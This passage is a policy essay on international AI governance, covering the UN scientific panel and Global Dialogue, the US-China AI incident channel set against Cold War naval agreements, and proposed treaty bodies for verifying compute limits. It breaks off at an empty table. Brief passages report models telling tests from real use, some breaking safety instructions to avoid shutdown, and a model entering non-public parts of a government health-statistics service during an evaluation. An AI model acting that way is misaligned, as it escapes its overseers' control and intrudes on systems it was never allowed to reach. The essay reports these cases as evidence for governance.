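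The negotiators could not agree on detailed working rules either, so they left them out. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, all member governments set the rules and approve the summaries, and an assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel can work much faster because no government approves its text. But governments find it harder to disown a summary they have approved, and the AI panel lacks that advantage.

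The two bodies have no budget of their own. The Secretary-General must support them from existing resources, and anyone may donate as long as the gift is public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the panel's first months. The UN's technology office coordinates the panel's secretariat. But according to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give it that role and wanted to draw on the wider UN system.

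Both bodies must stay out of military matters, a limit that grew stricter during the negotiations. The June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applied it to the resolution, and the United Nations draft of July extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The panel interprets the limit broadly and leaves autonomous weapons, and any chemical or biological risk that concerns the military, out of its work.

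The review clause in Resolution 79/325 is weak. When the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact at its session beginning in September 2027, it "may" consider and decide whether the arrangement continues. The NPT's extension clause, by comparison, required a decision. The resolution has no provision for what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. It describes the Dialogue as annual but sets a place only for the 2026 and 2027 sessions.

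### The vote on the panel

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the forty members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 UN members did not vote. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The American delegate had asked for the recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) quotes her calling the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Newsday (2026) also reports the objections that members had not been selected transparently and that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, said three UN agencies and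 offices had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, saying he had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Tunisia was the only other state to abstain, and the UN's account gives no reason for its abstention or for Paraguay's vote. Britain voted in favour but urged the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

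The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, but by late September it was openly opposing the project in the Security Council (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" at a summit in New Delhi in the same month as the panel vote (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The tone was slightly softer by June, when a State Department official still opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

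The panel cannot set or enforce any rule, so the charge of overreach is hard to defend. A worry about where the process might lead makes more sense, because the Dialogue's next co-chairs must try to agree on priorities for international governance.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and had three months to write its first report, which it released on 1 July. In the report, the panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but may not get it until it is too late to act (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

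The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable new models in 2025. Given these findings, only a few governments and companies would have to accept a limit on frontier models, the most capable of their time, for it to have an effect. They would have to accept it soon, because the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

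The panel's findings on verification are discouraging. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and in laboratory settings some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It also gives no estimate of what checking an AI agreement would require, whereas the seismologists in Geneva in 1958 could estimate how many stations a test ban would need.

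The panel also listed questions it could not answer with confidence, including how AI will affect jobs and productivity, and how much it raises the risk that someone deliberately causes a pandemic. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, but found limited evidence on whether they work. It cannot fill these gaps with its own experiments, because its mandate is to summarise existing research, and companies hold much of the relevant data.

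The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They refused to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The report comes close to a recommendation once, when it calls the existing forums for dialogue with AI developers "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and describes a UN platform as a promising option.

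Fudan University in Shanghai sees the report's main value in how quickly experts from different countries reached a high degree of consensus. The consensus was fairly loose, since no member had to endorse every point. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel has not explained how it secures and demonstrates its independence. This is partly because the resolution left the working rules to the panel.

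### The Geneva session and preparations for New York

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about economic growth and AI adoption.

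Most governments had not come to negotiate about safety. Among the groups that sent the organisers over 1,500 written submissions beforehand, only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, data and skills. Most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

The session ended without a decision or a joint declaration. Its product was an 18-page summary that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging on four points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

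- AI has large benefits for development, which governments must weigh against its risks;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries gain from it;
- governments must protect human rights, and children in particular;
- no government or company can govern AI alone.

None of these points mentions a limit, a test or a duty to warn other countries, and the third is not fully settled. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the statement by the main group of developing countries and China, while the European Union and Australia wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law. It also found very little on how to keep AI from endangering peace, and predicts that any commitments will be about access to the technology.

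The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, and the panel's first full report should be ready for it. The new co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because the resolution requires them to hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", as an input to the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The first co-chairs reported that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

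### The International AI Safety Report and the summits

Regular assessments of AI began before the UN organised its own. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the 30 countries attending commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio has led it from the start. A team of 96 experts published the first full edition in January 2025, and an update followed in October. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, released on 3 February 2026, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations (Vietnam Investment Review (2026)).

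| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly, 2025 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | British government, 2023 |
| Subject | All civilian AI, including jobs, languages and children | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Whatever the host chooses |
| Timing | Yearly, before each Dialogue | Full editions shortly before a summit | Britain 2023, South Korea 2024, France 2025, India 2026 |
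| Basis for continuing | Three-year terms and a possible review in 2027 | Support from governments | A willing host |

The two reports describe many of the same risks, Bengio worked on both, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report when it explains the evidence dilemma. The Safety Report is better suited to a safety agreement because it concentrates on the systems such an agreement would cover. The UN panel's advantage is mostly political. The Assembly appointed its members from every region, so governments that were not at Bletchley have less reason to dismiss its findings as someone else's.

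The summits have no treaty and no permanent seat, and their subject has drifted. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France an action summit and India an impact summit. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried at the Paris meeting to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". A single host cannot change the UN bodies' mandate, but that mandate is very broad, and safety is only one of seven subjects the resolution lists for the Dialogue.

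### How the two bodies could lead to binding rules

Unlike an arms control commission, the panel and the Dialogue have no rule to compare a state's conduct with, and they could meet for decades without getting one.

For that to change, the Assembly would first have to continue them after 2027, which its majority can do over American objections. The "common understandings" would then have to become specific enough to serve as a draft obligation, such as a duty to warn other governments of a dangerous incident. States would have to put the obligation in a treaty and ratify it, since an Assembly resolution on such a subject does not bind them. The Assembly could adopt the treaty text by vote, as it did with the test ban in 1996, but each state would still decide whether to ratify it.

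The treaty would also have to give the panel's findings some legal effect. The parties to the ozone treaty must review their controls after their assessment panels report, whereas no government has to do anything when the AI panel reports. And the panel would need data that companies now keep private, but its present mandate gives it no right to demand that data.

The non-military limit would also cause problems. Armed forces can use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, so a rule on training such models would affect military programmes even if it never mentioned them. Governments could change the mandate, or they could negotiate the rule elsewhere and ask the panel only for scientific advice. The second option looks easier because the whole Assembly would not have to reopen a limit it set so recently.

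### Evidence first or commitment first

Supporters think shared evidence and regular meetings have to come before rules. Guterres said at the report's release that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand" (United Nations, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's strength is its combination of universal membership and political legitimacy, though it concedes that including everyone makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. The center's earlier *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended that governments treat the first two sessions as one process and use the months between them to prepare for agreement.

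Two precedents give this view some support. The Geneva seismic experts had a network design ready when test ban talks finally began. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988, published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later. But the seismic experts had a single technical question and could run their own trials, while the AI panel covers everything from farming to deepfakes. The subjects it has named for future briefs include the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not how one country could verify another's promises about frontier models. The resolution would allow a working group on that question, and such a group would probably help negotiators more than another general survey.

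Sceptics answer that a universal forum produces only talk until the leading powers commit. Participants in a July 2026 meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. Outside their bilateral talks, the two governments have been building separate groups. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, has 24 signatories. Countries cleared minefields under a mine ban that the great powers had not joined, but a limit on frontier models without the United States and China would leave out nine tenths of the computing power in the panel's count.

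The disagreement is largely about why the United States is holding back. American officials' stated objection is to the UN having any authority over AI, and better reports can't answer that as they might answer doubts about the science. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case for the next few years. The panel's own evidence dilemma also weakens the argument for patience.

Supporters can reply that Washington opposed a full test ban for much of the time the seismologists were meeting, and their work was still useful later. The parallel is imperfect because Reagan's government backed the seismic research, while Trump's voted against the AI panel. But two American academics sit on the panel, and the State Department's interest in "real-world harms" leaves room for a modest step such as incident notification. If the common understandings of 2027 only repeat the four points from Geneva,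 governments will have little to review that September beyond a conference and a report.

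## Incident channels, from naval encounters to the U.S.-China AI dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed, outside the UN, to set up an incident channel for AI. An incident channel is an agreed line and procedure for one government to quickly notify another of a dangerous event. Each government has published a single sentence about the channel. The American and Soviet navies had a much fuller arrangement starting in 1972, and it is the best guide to what an AI channel still lacks.

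### How a notice travels

A channel starts with a trigger, the kind of event that calls for a notice. In the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, the trigger is a release of radiation that could affect safety in another country. If the trigger is vague, officials have to decide during an emergency whether to report, and they have a reason to wait, because reporting usually means admitting a failure.

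Someone then has to send the notice, and an official at the other end has to acknowledge it and pass it to people who can make decisions. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, staffed day and night and using agreed message formats. Under the 1986 convention, a country that reports an accident must also answer follow-up questions promptly, as far as it reasonably can.

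Afterwards the two sides compare their accounts and may change the rules. A telephone line alone provides only a means of sending the message.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships and aircraft followed each other for much of the Cold War. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet naval commander, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before the SALT I agreements were signed. It took effect immediately.

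Most of its rules concern behaviour that a captain or pilot can control. A ship watching another must keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights on their bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Ships in sight of each other must signal their intentions, using the international code or other signals the navies have agreed on. The navies drew up a list of short codes with which a ship could announce, for example, that it was about to launch aircraft or that its steering had failed.

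The agreement also provides for two kinds of notice. A navy warns shipping by radio, normally three to five days before a dangerous activity such as a missile test. After a collision or other incident, the American navy informs the Russian (formerly Soviet) naval attaché in Washington, and the Russian navy informs the American naval attaché in Moscow.

In 1973 the two governments added a protocol that protected civilian ships from simulated attacks and from objects dropped dangerously close to them. This was a small case of deepening, since the protocol created a new obligation and came out of a follow-up committee that the agreement had required. The committee's main task was to consider fixed minimum distances between ships. The Soviet side wanted them but the American navy did not, and the agreement never included any.

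The two navies review the agreement every year, alternating between Moscow and Washington. Admirals led the delegations during the Cold War, and officers brought photographs, film and ship's logs to support their complaints. Like the SALT commission, they met in private, and they left larger political disputes to others. The agreement renews itself every three years unless a party gives notice, so the navies have never had to negotiate an extension.

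The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, the United States cancelled the social events around the review and the Soviet Union postponed its visit. The meetings later resumed.

The published figures on incidents are incomplete and come from American sources. They show more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones in the year to June 1983, though the two counts may define incidents differently. The Soviet fleet was larger and more active by 1983, and U.S.-Soviet relations were close to their worst, so neither fewer encounters nor better relations explains the fall well. The agreement probably explains a good part of it.

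The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not stop governments from causing incidents on purpose. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. Moscow regarded those waters as its own, and the agreement covered only the high seas. The two governments settled the dispute in 1989 with a separate statement on warships' right to pass through coastal waters.

### The maritime talks with China

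The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provided for yearly meetings and working groups on safety at sea, but contained no rules of conduct comparable to those in the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement. The two militaries did not agree on such rules until 2014, and those rules are not legally binding.

China has repeatedly suspended military contacts, including these talks, over other disputes. It did so after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010, and after the speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022. The maritime talks resumed in April 2024.

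The talks were little help in an emergency. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. The two sides did not hold a special meeting under the maritime agreement until five months later. Telephone lines have not worked much better. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade bombing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

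Dangerous encounters began to increase almost a year before China suspended the talks, so the suspensions do not fully explain the increase. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years from autumn 2021, more than in the previous decade.

The American and Chinese navies' interests also differed more than the American and Soviet navies' had. Both Cold War navies sailed the world's oceans and watched each other, so both gained from safer surveillance. China objects to American surveillance near its coast, and rules that made these missions safer would also make them easier to continue. Beijing may find some risk of a collision useful as a deterrent.

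### Geneva, Lima and a lapse

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the delegations were mismatched, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

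Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* disagrees about the Americans, describing both teams as generalists and technical expertise as "sorely lacking". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science and industry ministries took part in a supporting role. The two sides may have differed mostly in purpose. Geopolitechs explains that China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risks. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to chip controls, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

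In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes this statement to the Geneva talks. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments negotiated only when and where to make it, since each had its own reasons for the policy and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. On that view the statement has almost no depth, though it was the first understanding on AI between the two leaders.

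The talks then stopped for two years, which Asia Society attributes mainly to their staffing. The American side consisted of White House and State Department officials, whose posts change with the president, and no technical agency had the authority to continue the work. Geopolitechs puts more weight on the new administration's lack of interest, because its dealings with China on AI centred on chips.

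### The revival after Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model publicly. It let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their systems. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for reviving the talks.

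Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no matching announcement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke publicly of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less sure, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to set them up while the two countries were competing.

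Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. In early September, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of copying American models by training on their output, which China denied. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry later said the first AI dialogue was part of that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

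### Two texts for one channel

Xi arrived in Washington three days later. On the morning of their main meeting, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi's opening remarks suggested that China's position was different. He called for AI to be "always under human control", and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted his remarks as some openness to setting limits.

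The governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together. The American text establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and provides for the next exchange "by November 2026" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text, which also appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents".

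The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but the Chinese text doesn't use the term. Most researchers reserve it for systems far more capable than people. The difference in meaning is harmless as long as officials remember what Trump meant, but a later official who took the American text literally could argue that it didn't cover an accident with an ordinary model.

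The two militaries promised to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, so an AI incident involving weapons could fall under either arrangement or both.

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

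Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is wider than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "major" is undefined, and neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A human who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would arguably satisfy it.

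BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump also said the leaders favoured some minimum safeguards for AI but had not discussed what these would be. It reports that he opposed strong regulation.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and accounts of Shenzhen describe a conversation between the leaders rather than a meeting of experts. The governments may count that conversation as the exchange, in which case the dialogue would have met its first deadline without the technical discussion Bessent had described.

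### What the governments have not settled

| | Incidents at Sea Agreement | U.S.-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Listed in the text | None published |
| Trigger for a notice | Collisions, damage and other incidents between the two navies | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined |
| Sender and recipient | Each navy, through the other's attaché | No office named |
| Duties after a notice | Discussion at the yearly review | None published |
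| Regular meetings | Yearly, between navies | A dialogue, with no published schedule after November 2026 |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that nobody had yet specified this, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert.

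One case shows why the threshold is hard to set. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might have seen the episode as an American intrusion into a government system. A prompt notice from Washington could have explained what happened, but only if OpenAI had detected the episode and told Washington, and an official there had thought it serious enough to report.

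A navy knows when one of its ships has hit something, but governments depend on companies to tell them about AI incidents, and no company has a stated role in the channel. A U.S. executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, but participation is voluntary.

Staffing the dialogue is just as difficult. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the officials who understand AI models have little power and their superiors cannot evaluate the models. The American centre with the most testing experience, part of the Commerce Department, has no regulatory authority, and in April the White House removed its new director after four days. Bessent leads the dialogue, but his Treasury staff is small and has little background in AI. In China, several ministries have a claim to the subject, but no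 body has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models.

### The case for the channel

Bessent argues that the two countries will go on competing and still need to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes a similar point. Lim and Kok quote him as saying that the channel does not require trust first, only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities. He thinks named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. His colleague Xiao Qian warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

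The naval record partly supports the case for an AI incident channel. The Americans and Soviets kept their agreement on naval incidents working through an arms race, and both navies could want fewer collisions without trusting each other's intentions. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a further argument from former American officials, that the talks give Washington insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses. That prospect may help win support in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little.

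### The doubts

Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, objects that the two countries share no criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no understanding of how to respond. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the channel is easily within reach but doubts that the governments will use it effectively. China's record with telephone lines is good reason for that doubt. An unanswered call can make a crisis worse, because the caller may take the silence as a sign of hostile intent.

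Chip controls are a less direct threat. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips and export controls among the disputes the summit left open. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, had argued months earlier that the controls need not prevent cooperation on safety, and MacCarthy and Schonander agreed. The summit went ahead despite the new restrictions. But the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, where chips are a central grievance. If those talks break down, the dialogue could stop too, much as the maritime talks stopped over Taiwan.

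Trump's opposition to regulation is less of an obstacle to requiring notice of accidents than to setting limits, because a duty to warn China about an accident would not slow any American company down. The administration has rejected global governance of AI, but a bilateral channel gives no authority to the UN or anyone else. China is willing to continue the dialogue but wants the UN to remain the main forum for global rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's views are a bigger obstacle to steps that might follow, such as shared safety tests or restrictions on release.

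MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments could discuss restrictions on release only after rebuilding a minimum of trust. For now, they want technical experts to hold regular exchanges on a short list of risks, without bargaining or seeking a treaty, and perhaps a promise that the governments will contact each other when something urgent happens. This avoids a fight over concessions but may give up too much, because the naval agreement worked through binding rules that captains could follow, and officers could complain about violations at the yearly meetings.

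So far the AI channel resembles the 1998 maritime talks more than the 1972 agreement, because the governments have promised to communicate but haven't said what conduct they expect. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Each government could name an office, and together they could specify two or three kinds of incident that require a notice. These modest steps wouldn't need a treaty or a Senate vote.

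## Designing a standing body for an AI safety agreement

A limit on frontier models would take more administration than a channel for reporting incidents. Somebody would have to count chips, handle compliance questions and revise the limit as training methods improved. In arms control, standing consultative bodies did much of this kind of work. Researchers have written the most detailed plans for a similar body for AI.

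### What the published proposals provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles. The institute is a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Article IV of the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴, so the ban would immediately prohibit training runs of that size.

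Article III gives the power to an Executive Council that at first has two members, the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, so either member can veto its technical body's proposals. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Under Article XI, a government that receives a compliance question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article XIII, the technical body can test newly trained models to see whether the thresholds need revising.

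Article XIV adds a review conference every three years. It also lets the Council amend the treaty by consensus, without ratification by the other parties. The United States and China could therefore change the other parties' obligations, which goes far beyond what simplified amendment procedures in arms treaties have allowed.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows from nuclear energy institutions and describes stages instead of treaty articles. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, member states would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

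Two reports cover what such a body could check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how to locate chips and show that nobody is using them for a large training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways of checking, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff.

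| | Review | Disputes | Changes to thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Conference every three years, plus tests of new models | Answer within five days, then the Council | By the technical body, subject to veto |
| Belfield | AI summits with a permanent secretariat | No separate procedure; a state that fails the standards loses access to chips | Expected to rise with the largest models |
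| Baker and colleagues | Not covered | Methods of gathering evidence | Left to separate analysis |

These plans propose different rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which name a compute threshold. Those four would prohibit training runs starting at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The paper leaves to future research who would run the system, what would trigger a response and how the parties would settle disputes.

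### Mandate and membership

A standing body's mandate could cover only implementation and compliance, or it could also include negotiating further limits. The Standing Consultative Commission had permission to negotiate, but neither government used it. An AI agreement would therefore need to require its standing body to decide certain matters by a set date, most importantly whether the compute limit still serves its purpose.

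Belfield would also have the agency promote access to AI, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. That could attract the many governments that put computing power and skills first at the UN's Global Dialogue. It would do little for the United States and China, which already have the technology.

Membership could range from two states to all of them. In a commission of two, each member has a veto, while the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a large membership can outvote a reluctant power. An effective limit on AI needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They would invite every state to join but leave the decisions to the Council. Belfield expects an agency of American allies without China, because of the chip controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency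 would be easier to set up, but it could not reassure the United States and China about each other.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. It is also outside the NPT, yet IAEA inspectors monitor nuclear activities there under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

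### Secrets, staff and data

An AI body would have the same reason to meet in private as the SALT commission. It would also have a second reason, because a missile inspector can't carry off a missile, but someone could take an AI model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces.

The 2025 draft deals with this awkwardly. Developers must show the technical body all the code and data for a monitored run, and inspectors may not take storage devices away. Yet Article X requires the body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives. If Article X is applied literally, an American company that sought approval for a run would be giving its methods to the Chinese government. Baker and colleagues propose instead that equipment vetted by both sides analyse the confidential data and report only whether the declared activity was real.

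National agencies, a shared staff or an outside panel like those of the ozone treaty could do the body's technical work. Most knowledge of frontier AI risks is outside government. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly.

Such a group could start before any treaty, as the Geneva seismologists did. It would have plenty to test, because many verification methods are not yet developed enough to withstand a state determined to cheat. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections of data centres could often substitute for the missing technology.

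The parties could exchange simple notices, a register of chips or continuous measurements. New START shows why routine data matter, because American confidence about Russian warheads fell once inspections and data exchanges stopped. The 2025 draft requires a register, updated every 90 days, of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. It also requires two weeks' notice before chips are moved.

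Unlike a missile in a silo, a registered chip has more than one use, and could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs what its chips did and inspectors rerun a sample of the work on computers both sides trust. The operator then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large training run. The first register would be the hardest to check. By the estimates Koopmanschap and Barten use, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Better tracing might still leave about a million unaccounted for.

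### How fast a compute cap loses its meaning

An AI agreement would need limits that its parties can tighten without a new treaty, as the parties to the ozone treaty can. Developers learn to get more out of each training operation, so a fixed limit on operations allows better models every year. The limit of 1,550 warheads, by contrast, allowed as many warheads in 2026 as in 2011.

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and better methods make each operation *r* times as effective every year. After *t* years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 10²⁶ × *r*ᵗ operations at the start. Scher and colleagues set *r* at three, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate. It combines 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and compares models' scores with their training compute. It estimates that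 the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, or ninefold if measured by the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

| Time between reviews | Growth at 3× a year | At 6× | At 9× |
|---|---|---|---|
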